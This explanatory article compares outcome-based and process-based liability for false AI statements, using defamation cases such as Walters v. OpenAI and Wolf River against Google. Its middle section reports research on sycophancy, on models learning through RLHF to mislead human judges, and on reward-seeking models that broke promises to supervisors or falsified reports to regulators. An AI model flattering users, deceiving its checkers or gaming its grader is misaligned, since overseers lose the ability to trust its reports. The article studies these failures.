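# Process-based versus outcome-based liability for misleading AI outputs

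## What is the difference between judging an AI's answer and judging how it was made?

Liability for misleading AI outputs determines who pays when an AI system gives an answer that is false or leaves a reasonable reader with a false belief. Outcome-based liability depends on what the system said and the harm that resulted, however careful the company was. Process-based liability depends on how people designed, trained, tested, monitored or corrected the system. American and European law use both, often within a single claim. Which one legislators and courts choose affects who wins in court and what AI companies have reason to fix.

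Suppose a homeowner asks a chatbot about a local roofing firm, and the chatbot falsely says that a court has convicted the firm of fraud. The homeowner believes the answer and cancels a $50,000 contract.

A similar case has reached a court in Minnesota. Wolf River Electric's complaint against Google, *Wolf River Google AI Lawsuit* (2025), alleges that Google falsely stated on its search page that the state's attorney general was suing the solar installer over deceptive sales. The firm says that none of the four sources Google listed supported the statement, and that the attorney general's notice named ten parties to the real lawsuit, none of them Wolf River. According to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI generated claims*, a customer ended a $150,000 contract after reading the statement, and the firm puts its lost sales for 2024 at $25 million. Google denies defamation.

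Under a purely outcome-based rule, a court hearing the roofing firm's case would need to know very little about AI. It would ask whether the statement was false, whether readers would take it to be about this firm, and whether the homeowner cancelled because of it. A screenshot, a search of court records and the homeowner's testimony would probably be enough. Under a process-based rule, the court would also want the developer's files, which the roofer would have to obtain. It would ask whether the company knew that its model invented criminal records, how often it tested for that, what it could have done at reasonable cost, and what happened to complaints. If the company had good answers, the roofer could prove the statement false and still recover nothing.

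### Strict liability and negligence

The two approaches correspond roughly to an old division in tort law, the branch of private law that lets people who have been wronged sue whoever wronged them. Judging the answer resembles strict liability, a duty to pay for harm without proof of carelessness. Judging how the answer was made resembles negligence, which means causing harm by failing to take the care a reasonable person would have taken. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of the Common Law of Torts* (2003) illustrates the difference with dynamite blasting and driving. A blaster has a duty not to injure people by blasting, and breaks it whenever the blast injures someone, whatever precautions the blaster took. A driver has only a duty not to injure people by driving carelessly, so a driver who took reasonable care and still hit a pedestrian owes nothing.

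The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) lists four elements that a claimant ordinarily has to prove to win in negligence: a duty of care, a breach of it, an injury that the law recognises, and a causal link between the breach and the injury. To prove the causal link, the claimant must show that the injury would not have happened without the breach and that the defendant could reasonably have anticipated it. For the roofer, recognised injury is a serious obstacle, because a cancelled contract is a purely financial loss and American courts are less willing to hear negligence claims over such losses.

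Negligence does not require bad intentions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of the Common Law of Torts* describes the leading case, in which a farmer was warned that his hayrick might catch fire. He tried to reduce the risk but increased it, and the fire spread to a neighbour's cottages. The court accepted that he had done his best but held him liable, because the standard was what a reasonable person would have done. Sincerity would not excuse an AI developer either. But someone would have to decide what a reasonable developer does, in an industry whose methods change from year to year.

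Partly for that reason, some scholars would avoid the inquiry into fault by imposing strict or product liability. *Acting with AI* (2026), a paper on AI agents, describes this as a prominent line of scholarship that includes work by Vladeck and by Morgan. *Acting with AI* itself defends a fault-based approach where a court can reconstruct how a person and an AI system planned something together, but it concedes that strict liability compensates victims better where that evidence does not exist.

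The correspondence is only rough because "strict" liability seldom means liability for every harm. Under American product liability, the usual example of a strict rule, the claimant must still show that the product was defective. For some defects, this means examining the developer's choices. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes a drift towards negligence in cases about design and warnings, where the claimant has to identify a reasonable alternative design or a missing warning. Manufacturing defects, where an individual item is made incorrectly, remain under a truly strict rule. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, similarly observe that a court comparing a product's design with alternatives is in effect considering how much care the maker took. In Canada, according to the law firm Torys' *Who is responsible when AI causes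 harm?*, product liability is a matter of negligence.

### Trigger, excuse and remedy

So the name of a legal regime is a poor guide to what a court will examine. It is more useful to separate three elements that every regime has. The trigger is the event or conduct that exposes the defendant to liability. The excuse is whatever frees the defendant from liability, whichever side has to prove it. The remedy is what the court or authority orders. In a battery lawsuit, for instance, the trigger is an intended harmful contact, consent is an excuse, and the usual remedy is money.

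Legislators and judges need not make all three choices the same way. US defamation law has an output trigger, a false statement that damages someone's reputation, but the claimant must also prove the required degree of fault. Public figures must prove actual malice, which means that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. How to prove this about a statement no human wrote is unsettled. Calvert (2026), in *Defamation by AI Hallucination*, discusses the problem through the activist Robby Starbuck's suit against Google, in which Starbuck offers a novel theory for establishing actual malice.

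The EU's new product liability law combines the two approaches differently. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and the manufacturer is liable even if it was not at fault. But the manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time could not have revealed the defect. This defence depends on what anyone could have known, so a developer that simply failed to look cannot rely on it.

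Remedies vary in the same way. Damages compensate for harm and leave the defendant to decide what, if anything, to change. An injunction, which orders someone to do or stop doing something, can target particular words. Connor reports for the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle that a Munich court ordered Google to stop spreading false claims from an AI-generated search summary. Google said it would appeal. A regulator might instead order a company to retest its system.

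| Regime | Trigger | Excuse | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defamation (US) | False statement that harms a reputation (output) | Lack of the required fault (process) | Damages; sometimes an order to stop repeating the statement |
| Product liability | Defect that causes harm (output or process, depending on the defect) | In EU law, a defect nobody could have discovered (process) | Damages |
| Consumer protection | Practice likely to mislead ordinary consumers (mainly output) | Seldom any; care usually does not count | Orders to stop, refunds, penalties |
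| Negligence | Careless conduct that causes harm (process) | Reasonable care (process) | Damages |
| Advance regulation | Breach of a required procedure, even without harm (process) | Compliance with the procedure (process) | Corrective orders, withdrawal from the market, fines |

Consumer protection comes closest to a pure outcome rule, while negligence and advance regulation are process-based. These regimes do not all protect the same people. The roofing firm's natural claim is defamation. It would struggle in negligence, for the reason already given. The EU directive would not help it, because only natural persons can claim, pure economic loss does not count, and the directive treats AI software, but not information, as a product. Consumer protection mainly serves the homeowner, or an authority acting for many homeowners. This matters when comparing incentives, because a strict rule that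 excludes most victims of false statements may put less pressure on a developer than a lenient rule that lets them claim.

### Before the harm and after it

The roofer can sue in tort only after suffering a loss. Under advance regulation, an authority can act against a company that skipped a required step even if its chatbot has not yet misled anyone. The main example is the EU's AI Act, which the European Commission's *AI Act* page describes as a set of risk-based rules for developers and deployers. Authorities began enforcing the act and its new transparency rules on 2 August 2026, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026). Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that the heavier duties on standalone high-risk systems, including risk management, data governance and human oversight, will not apply until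 2 December 2027.

High-risk uses include scoring exams, sorting job applications and deciding who gets a loan. A chatbot that answers questions about roofers does not fit easily among them. The act's most obvious requirement for such a chatbot is that users be told they are dealing with an AI, which would not have helped the firm.

Rules set in advance can still matter in a later lawsuit. Under the product liability directive, a court should presume that a product is defective if it breaches mandatory safety requirements or if the manufacturer refuses to disclose court-ordered evidence. So a breach of procedure can help prove a claim that is nominally about the product. Member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026 (EU Monitor, *Directive 2024/2853*, 2024). A companion proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made fault-based claims easier to prove,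 but the Commission withdrew it. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, discusses the resulting gaps with the Italian MEP Brando Benifei. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reported that lawmakers were split over bringing such rules back.

### Developer and deployer

The developer is the company that trains the model. The deployer is the business that offers a service built on a model, often one made by someone else. The AI Act's categories are slightly different. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a "provider" as anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it under their own name. A home-repair website that puts its own brand on a chatbot could therefore be a provider even if it did not train the model.

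Suppose that the roofer's trouble began on such a website. Its owner can filter answers, rewrite the chatbot's instructions or change supplier, but in most cases cannot retrain the underlying model. If liability stops with the deployer, it affects the developer only through contract terms and lost customers. Courts do hold deployers responsible. Torys cites a Canadian tribunal that made an airline honour what its website chatbot had wrongly told a passenger about company policy. Developers also have an argument against bearing all the liability. Gabison and Xian point out that AI providers may resist liability because they cannot anticipate how their customers will use the system.

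One answer is joint and several liability, which lets the victim collect the full sum from any responsible party. The EU directive adopts it where a defective component, such as a model, is built into someone else's product. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) proposes a version for negligent parties in US generative AI cases. The paper's experiment with mock jurors suggests that jurors are unlikely to invent fault in an innocent deployer so that the victim can collect from someone solvent, although real juries hear longer arguments and decide about real money.

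### Output patches and structural fixes

After the roofer complains, the developer could add a filter that blocks any answer linking the firm's name to fraud, or make the chatbot decline questions about the firm. Either would be an output patch, which blocks or rewrites particular answers without fixing the underlying cause. It would protect the roofer, but the chatbot would be as likely as before to produce a similar answer about the plumber in the next street.

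A structural fix is a change to training, evaluation or system design that lowers the general rate of misleading outputs. The developer might train the model to answer "I don't know" when it has no good evidence about a firm, or build the system so that it reports a conviction only after finding the court record. The purpose is to protect firms that have never complained, but whether the changes work depends on why models produce false statements.

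Some measures fall in between. A filter on every unsourced claim about a criminal conviction is still a filter, but it would protect many firms at once. To classify such a measure, an evaluator can ask the chatbot about a thousand firms that nobody has complained about, before and after the change, and count the false accusations each time. If the count barely changes, the developer has made a patch, whatever it calls the work. Google's public reply in the Wolf River dispute, quoted in Futurism's *Pants on Fire*, was that "we acted quickly to fix it", which could describe either kind of repair.

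Peter Henderson, a computer scientist and lawyer, warned in Stanford HAI's *Who Is Liable When Generative AI Says Something Harmful?* (2023) that American law might reward a hands-off approach to safety. The more a company shapes what its model says, the weaker its claim to Section 230, the statute that protects online services from liability for other people's content.

The test for any liability rule is whether it rewards a structural fix or only an output patch. An order to stop repeating one sentence about one roofer does not reward a structural fix, because a patch fully satisfies it. Damages for every false accusation could reward one if enough of the injured firms sue. A duty of care could too, if courts examine how often the model makes such accusations and not just whether the developer documented that it had considered the problem.

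## Why do language models mislead people, and which fixes reach the cause?

The developer in the roofing example can make a structural fix only if it knows why its chatbot invents convictions. Researchers have found three causes in how developers train and test language models. Standard tests reward a guess more than an admission of ignorance. Training on human approval rewards answers that people like, whether or not they are true. And a model trained against an automated grader may learn to produce whatever scores well instead of what its developers wanted.

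### Guessing

Developers make a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. In post-training, developers turn it into an assistant, partly through reinforcement learning, which scores the model's answers and makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

Hallucinations, meaning confident, plausible and false statements, begin in pretraining. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proved a link between two tasks: writing true statements, and telling true statements from false ones. Any language model can attempt the second task, because it assigns a probability to every statement and one can read a high probability as "true". In slightly simplified notation, their theorem is:

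err ≥ 2 × err_class − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's statements that are false, and err_class is the share it misjudges in a test made up of equal parts true statements and random false ones. |V|/|E| is the ratio of valid answers to plausible wrong ones, which is only 1/364 for a birthday because one date is right and 364 are wrong. δ measures how far the model's probabilities depart from the frequencies in its training text, and pretraining tends to keep it small. So a model that cannot tell true birthdays from false ones will also write false ones.

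Language models rarely make spelling mistakes because spelling follows patterns they can learn, but birthdays follow no such pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors.

Facts about a local roofing firm, like an obscure person's birthday, appear in training data less often than the name of a national capital. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley, 2023) describes what models produce about little-known people as a "best guess". An early version of ChatGPT falsely reported that Lemley, a law professor, had been found liable for misappropriating trade secrets. The paper suggests this happened because Lemley had written academic articles about trade secrets, so his name and the subject often occurred together.

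Hallucination is still not inevitable. *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary by ChatGPT's developer, OpenAI, points out that a model can decline to answer when it is uncertain. Post-training could teach models to do so, but the scoring of standard tests gives developers a reason not to teach this.

Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for both a wrong answer and "I don't know". A model with probability p of being right earns p points on average by guessing and 0 by abstaining, so guessing scores higher on average whenever p is above zero, even if the model is guessing someone's birthday at random.

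Now suppose a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a confidence threshold chosen by the examiner. The average score from answering becomes:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score for answering is positive only if p(1 − t) is greater than (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. For t = 0.75, the penalty is 3 points. (The 2025 paper misprints it as 2.) A model that is 80% likely to be right should answer, because its expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2. A model that is 60% likely to be right should abstain, because its expected score is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 0.5 and 9 points for a threshold of 0.9. Liability for false statements would affect a developer in much the same way, by making a wrong answer cost more than no answer.

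Few tests work like this. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but under its marking guide "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer that contains a hallucination.

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) put 4,326 short factual questions to four leading models of late 2025. They then had each model answer twice, judge whether its two answers agreed, and abstain if they did not. This check reduced errors in all four models but also lowered their accuracy, the share of questions they answered correctly. For OpenAI's GPT-5, the reported scores imply that wrong answers fell from 44% of questions to 14%, while right answers fell from 49%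 to 42%. Most users would probably accept that exchange, but the developer would have seen GPT-5 drop on a leaderboard that counts only right answers.

When the researchers wrote the scoring rule into each question, the check raised every model's score at every penalty they tried, including zero, where they used the second answer to pick the better of the two. The experiment shows which scoring rule rewards caution, but the researchers did not train a model under new rules, so it is still only a prediction that better benchmarks would produce more honest models. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI, and the company's own practice fits their account. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), in spring 2025 the company was using hallucination tests more to track progress than to block a launch.

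### Error rates in 2026

How often models appear to hallucinate depends heavily on the denominator. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark from the AI comparison company Artificial Analysis, tests models on factual questions in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. Its accuracy figure is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly. Its net score runs from −100 to 100, with points added for right answers, points subtracted for wrong ones and no reward or penalty for refusals. Its hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals.

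Under that last definition, a model that got 95 questions right and 5 wrong would have a hallucination rate of 100%. A model that got 10 right and 5 wrong and declined the other 85 would have a rate of about 6%, even though both models gave false answers to 5 questions in 100.

In autumn 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the best net score, 54, with a hallucination rate of 11%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 was the most accurate, at 68%, but its net score was 46. If the net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, Gemini 4 Carbon answered about 59% of the questions correctly and 5% wrongly, while Claude Fable 5.1 answered about 22% wrongly. A test that counted only right answers would rank Claude Fable 5.1 first, although it gave more than four times as many wrong answers as Gemini 4 Carbon.

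These figures do not measure how often everyday answers are false, because the benchmark's owner removes questions that have become too easy. They also do not cover flattery, whether readers believe what they are told, or obscure firms and private individuals, who are the most likely victims of an invented conviction. Measuring harm like the roofer's would require someone to run the thousand-firm test.

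### Training on approval

Many questions have no answer key that a computer could use for marking, so developers ask people to judge the answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they train a second model to predict these judgements and use its predictions to score the main model's answers. This works well as long as people can recognise a good answer. If they prefer agreement or confidence to accuracy, training can produce sycophancy, a tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

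OpenAI gave an unusually detailed account of one such failure. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, but it did not isolate each change's contribution.

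None of OpenAI's launch tests measured sycophancy. The standard tests gave good results, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it, though some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update because of the users' reaction, a decision it later called wrong. The company already had a written standard against sycophancy, but it did little good without a test for compliance. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, has an entire section against sycophancy.

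On the Sunday night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. This reduced much of the harm within hours but didn't change the model's training. The next day the company began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then promised measures that, unlike the first two steps, would apply to the next update. It would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and treat hallucination and deception as possible reasons to stop a launch.

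Users could often see the flattery in the GPT-4o episode for themselves, but an earlier experiment found a less visible effect. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. They tried two models for scoring the answers, one built from evaluations of similar answers and one from the general preferences of chatbot users. They rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had shown that human checkers rely on simple tests.

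They then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew the programming language Python to judge the answers before and after training. Readers had three minutes for each answer and programmers ten, and both groups earned more for correct judgements. After training, people approved more of the answers, by 6 to 14 percentage points depending on the set-up, while the answers became barely more correct. The judges also became worse at catching mistakes:

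| Task and reward | Wrong answers that people accepted before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained models had become better at defending errors, although nobody had designed the reward to encourage deception. On the reading task, they invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for the wrong option. On the programming task, they wrote code that was hard to read but passed the checkers' own tests.

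Wen and colleagues also trained models on the correct answers instead of the proxies for human judgement. Those models improved at the tasks, and their remaining errors misled people far less often, which is good evidence that the flawed reward was the cause. But the models were small and are now old, and the judges had limited time, so the size of the effect today is unknown. Ordinary users, however, probably spend less than three minutes checking an answer and aren't paid to find errors.

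### Learning what the grader rewards

For tasks such as programming, developers often use automated graders, which do not tire or respond to flattery. But a model can learn to work out what the grader checks and aim for that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model and one that follows its developers' intentions act identically as long as the grader rewards the right behaviour.

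The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, separated the two by changing what a model learned about its grader. They trained one copy of the model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos, in which the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. They trained a second copy on documents with those preferences reversed. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a particular editing tool, but could complete its programming task only by breaking the promise.

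Researchers ran this test on versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. An early version broke its promise 40% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewarded completion, and 24% of the time when they described one that rewarded honesty. For a late version the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. A second test, in which the model could avoid trouble by falsifying reports to a regulator, showed the same pattern.

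The team also tried the method on harmless matters of programming style, across 14 sets of tasks. The influence of the grader's supposed preferences again grew during training, while the balance between other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed much less. The growth was clear on some tasks and uncertain on others. The study shows that ordinary reinforcement learning can make a model's honesty depend on what it has learned about its grader. It does not show that chatbots invent convictions to please a grader, because all of the tasks involved programming or an AI agent at work, and the versions of o3 were not the ones OpenAI released.

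If a model recognises the thousand-firm test as a test, a drop in false accusations there may not carry over to ordinary users. More training against bad answers is not a reliable fix either. Højmark and colleagues argue that it may change only what the model has learned about which behaviour earns a reward in particular settings, and leave the general tendency in place.

### Fixes, from the shallowest to the deepest

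The table ranks the main fixes by how close they come to these causes.

| Fix | What it changes | Cause it reaches | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclaimer | Nothing in the answer | None | Almost none |
| Name filter | Answers about one person or firm | None | True answers about that name |
| Topic filter | Answers on a whole subject | None | True answers on that subject |
| Checking against sources | Unsupported answers | Missing knowledge, but not the reward for guessing | Speed, computing, and questions that no source settles |
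| Training to abstain | Answers given with low confidence | Guessing | Some right answers, and places on leaderboards |
| Changed reward and evaluation | What the model learns to do | Guessing and approval; reward-seeking only in part | Expert labour and slower launches |

Disclaimers rank last because they leave every false statement in place and rely on the reader to find it. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, the judges knew that the answers might be wrong and earned more if they caught the errors, but they still accepted about two thirds of the RLHF-trained model's wrong answers on the reading task. A disclaimer is unlikely to help readers catch more.

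A name filter is a quick response to a legal threat, but it only patches the model's output. A topic filter protects more people but makes the model much less useful. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* illustrates this loss in another field, where Anthropic's protective policies lead Claude Fable 5 to refuse some questions. When testers passed the refused questions to an older model, the two models together scored 93.18% on a graduate-level science test. When testers counted refusals as failures, the score was 55.56%. A chatbot that refused every question about criminal records would also be useless to a homeowner checking on a roofer who really had committed fraud.

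A filter that caught only false statements would avoid this drawback, but it would need a reliable way to recognise them. Wen and colleagues tried a detector based on a model's internal activity, but it did little or no better than chance on models that had become misleading through ordinary RLHF. A similar method had been almost perfect at spotting flawed programs from a model that researchers had deliberately sabotaged.

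Checking answers against sources gets closer to the cause, because it supplies facts that the model never learned. In the strictest form, which Henderson and colleagues discuss, the system can only quote existing text. This removes most opportunities for invention, but also most reasons to use a chatbot. Looser forms let the model search and then write in its own words. Kalai and colleagues accept that search reduces hallucinations but note that ordinary scoring still rewards a guess whenever the search finds nothing conclusive. A system can also show links without checking them, as Wolf River's complaint illustrates.

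Training a model to abstain deals with guessing directly, but it is difficult to decide how sure the model should be before it answers. Kalai and colleagues point out that a made-up meaning for an acronym does less harm than a false weight limit for a lift. A threshold strict enough for criminal accusations would make a chatbot decline too many questions about film trivia, so the threshold should rise with the stakes. Telling the model to be careful does not achieve this. In the 2026 experiment, the question stated the penalty for a wrong answer, yet when the penalty was 3 or 9 points, all four models scored below zero, which is worse than if they had never answered.

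A deployer that cannot retrain the model can still get part of the benefit by using the agreement check that cut GPT-5's errors by two thirds. The check calls the model three times for each question instead of once, which makes every answer slower and more expensive.

Changing the reward and the evaluation reaches furthest because it alters what the model learns, but it also takes the most work. Wen and colleagues could train on correct answers because their tasks came with answer keys, which experts working without time limits had helped to produce. They consider such expert judgement too expensive for training at scale. Some useful changes are far cheaper. For example, OpenAI could have reduced the weight of thumbs-up ratings or run a sycophancy test before launch, and a delay of a few weeks would have cost less than a public withdrawal.

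Even a better reward may not remove reward-seeking. A model that tries to satisfy its grader is at best as honest as the grader requires, and nobody knows how it will behave where it expects no grading. Højmark and colleagues recommend measuring the tendency throughout training and looking for ways to reduce it, but they offer no method that eliminates it.

### What one developer can change alone

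Each developer decides how it uses human approval. It chooses the reward signals, their weights and the tests that can stop a launch, and OpenAI changed its launch process on its own. Outsiders seldom have the saved versions of a model from partway through its training, so a developer can keep evidence of reward-seeking to itself. Even a developer that wants to fix reward-seeking has no proven remedy.

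Guessing is different because a developer that fixes it may fall in the rankings. On the benchmark that Kalai and colleagues used, OpenAI's older o4-mini answered almost everything and was wrong more than three quarters of the time. The company's newer GPT-5-mini abstained often and made far fewer errors, but its accuracy was slightly lower. A company can accept a worse ranking for the sake of honesty, but it cannot by itself change the tests that customers and journalists use to compare it with its rivals.

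Kalai and colleagues would therefore state a penalty for errors in each question of the dominant benchmarks, instead of adding more specialised tests for hallucination. Leaderboard operators would have to cooperate. There are signs that developers will compete on such terms. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched its benchmark in November 2025, the best models had net scores only slightly above zero. Its top reported score was 33 by spring 2026 and 54 by autumn, on a revised test that was harder for most models. Some of that rise comes from better knowledge rather than greater caution. Still, teaching a model to say "I don't know" now improves its position on at least one public ranking.

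## How does US defamation law treat a false statement made by a model?

The details vary between American states, but to win a defamation claim the roofing firm would generally have to prove a false statement of fact about it, publication, fault and harm. Most of the legal uncertainty is about fault, the only element that concerns the people who built and ran the chatbot rather than what it wrote and what happened next.

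A statement of fact is one that evidence could prove true or false, such as "this firm has a fraud conviction". Courts consider how an ordinary reader would take the words, and AI companies encourage readers to trust their models by, for example, advertising high bar exam scores. The law professor Eugene Volokh (2024), in *First Amendment Limits on AI Liability*, therefore rejects comparisons of chatbots to Ouija boards and Scrabble tiles drawn from a bag. Some scholars doubt that a chatbot states facts, since it only predicts words.

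Publication means communicating the statement to someone other than its subject. One reader is enough, so the homeowner's conversation with the chatbot would count, but the roofer's own would not. According to the media-law blog Inforrm, each new answer to a user is a separate publication. Proving that anyone saw the statement is difficult because chatbot conversations are private and the developer holds the logs. The roofer has evidence because the homeowner explained why the $50,000 contract fell through.

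### Why the claimant has to prove fault

Defamation law used to be close to an outcome-based regime. Under the traditional common law, a publisher could be liable for a false and damaging statement however carefully it had checked the facts. Liability now requires more than a false statement, a reader and a loss.

In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech requires a public official suing for defamation to prove actual malice, meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. The Court overturned an Alabama jury's award of $500,000 to a city commissioner over errors in a civil rights advertisement. It later extended the rule to public figures. The newspaper's files contained articles that contradicted the advertisement, but the Court held that this did not prove the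 newspaper knew the advertisement was false, because the people responsible for publishing it had to have that knowledge themselves. By the same reasoning, an accurate article in a model's training data would not prove that the developer knew the model's answer was false.

*Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974) set the rule for private people. A magazine had falsely implied that Gertz, a Chicago lawyer, had a criminal record. The Court held that states may set their own standard for private claimants, without requiring actual malice, as long as they require some fault. Most have chosen negligence. The Court also required proof of actual malice for punitive damages and for presumed damages, which are awarded without proof of loss. In 1985 it relaxed this limit on damages for statements about matters of private concern, in a case that resembled the roofer's. The credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had wrongly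 told five subscribers that a building contractor had filed for bankruptcy.

Under these rulings, the roofer must show carelessness as well as falsity, so liability depends partly on the developer's process. If *Gertz* applies to AI output, legislators cannot remove the requirement to show carelessness by making developers strictly liable for defamatory falsehoods.

### Walters v. OpenAI

*Defamation in the AI Age*, by the law firm Haynes Boone, describes *Walters v. OpenAI* as the first known thoroughly reasoned American decision on AI defamation. AEI's *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025) sets out the facts. In May 2023 Frederick Riehl, the editor of a gun news site, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit brought by the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. ChatGPT accurately summarised passages that Riehl pasted in. When he gave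 it a link instead, it said it could not read documents online. After he tried twice more, it produced a summary in which the foundation accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzling its money. The real lawsuit contained no such accusation. Riehl found within 90 minutes that the summary was wrong and never published it.

Judge Tracie Cason of the Georgia Superior Court ruled for OpenAI on 19 May 2025, after the parties had gathered evidence but before trial. Cason gave three independent reasons.

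One reason was that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the summary as fact. ChatGPT had produced messages that it could not open the link and that its knowledge cutoff was September 2021, before the lawsuit began. OpenAI had also repeatedly warned users about errors, and Riehl knew from experience that ChatGPT's output was sometimes made up.

Cason also found that OpenAI was not at fault, in a ruling whose main passages Goldman quotes in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*. Walters offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done, and argued instead that OpenAI was negligent to release a product it knew would hallucinate. Cason answered that this would make a developer liable "no matter the care it took to reduce the risk of errors", which is strict liability rather than negligence. Walters was also a public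 figure, at least on this subject, and could not show actual malice. OpenAI's expert testified that the company led the industry in its efforts to avoid such errors, and Walters called no witness to dispute this.

Finally, Walters admitted having suffered no actual harm, and could not seek punitive damages without first having asked for a retraction.

Walters would probably have lost under most versions of defamation law, because the only reader was sceptical and he suffered no loss. The decision also comes from a single trial court, and Haynes Boone doubts that the same facts will recur. It is therefore weak guidance for a case like the roofer's, in which the reader believed the chatbot and cancelled a contract.

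The Walters ruling's treatment of negligence could still influence other courts. Goldman points out that a company as large as OpenAI practically sets the industry standard by which a court would judge it. That standard may be low, because most popular benchmarks give no credit for answering "I don't know", and a developer could match its rivals' practice and still train its models to guess. A claimant trying to show that the whole industry is careless needs evidence of a better practice, and Walters presented none.

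### Disclaimers

OpenAI's warnings helped its defense on two issues: what the statement meant and whether the company was at fault. Goldman notes that if warnings are enough to defeat liability, lawsuits over hallucinations have little future. A developer could then avoid paying damages for false accusations without reducing how often its model makes them.

Volokh argues that warnings should not have this effect. A newspaper cannot escape liability by printing a notice that some of its stories may be wrong. People who repeat a rumour can be liable for it even though everyone knows that rumours are unreliable. And a homeowner who accepts a chatbot's terms of service cannot give up the roofer's right to sue. Volokh's argument seems more persuasive than the broad reading of *Walters*, because a warning that any answer might be wrong gives the homeowner no specific reason to doubt the answer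 about the roofer. Riehl, in *Walters*, did have specific reasons for doubt, including ChatGPT's statement that it could not read the document it then summarised.

Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, asks whether courts will give disclaimers less weight as people come to trust AI more. So far, judges in two later cases have declined to treat disclaimers as grounds for dismissing claims. In Delaware, Judge Adams (2026), in *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, refused to consider Google's disclaimers before there was evidence of their wording and of which users had seen them. Adams added that Delaware law does not require proof that a reader believed the statement. In an Illinois case brought by James Keene, the court treated the presence of a disclaimer as a disputed fact, according to *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google*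 (2026), a report by Bot Mutiny, a website that follows AI lawsuits. Either court could still accept a disclaimer as a defence once it has the evidence.

### A private company with measurable losses

Wolf River Electric's suit against Google would be a better test of negligence than *Walters*. Customers allegedly believed the AI summary and cancelled, and Wolf River, a solar installer, would probably have to prove only negligence because it is a private company. According to Libertarian Guide's *Large Libel Models*, the claimants also include four of the company's officers, whom some of the summaries allegedly named.

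If none of Google's listed sources supported the statement about the attorney general, an automatic comparison of the summary with those sources could have flagged the alleged error. Walters lacked this kind of evidence about feasible precautions. Google could reply that such checks are slow or unreliable, and both sides would need experts.

Cason held that the accusation against Walters, which purported to come from a public lawsuit, was a matter of public concern. If a Minnesota court took the same view of a supposed lawsuit by the attorney general, Wolf River could not rely on presumed damages without proving actual malice. Otherwise it would have to prove its losses, and cancelled contracts are good evidence of loss.

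No court had reached any of these questions as of the latest available account. PPC Land reports that Wolf River filed the suit in a state court on 11 March 2025. Google moved it to federal court, and in July Wolf River asked for it to be sent back to state court. Haynes Boone, writing in or after September 2025, described that request as still pending.

### Whose state of mind counts?

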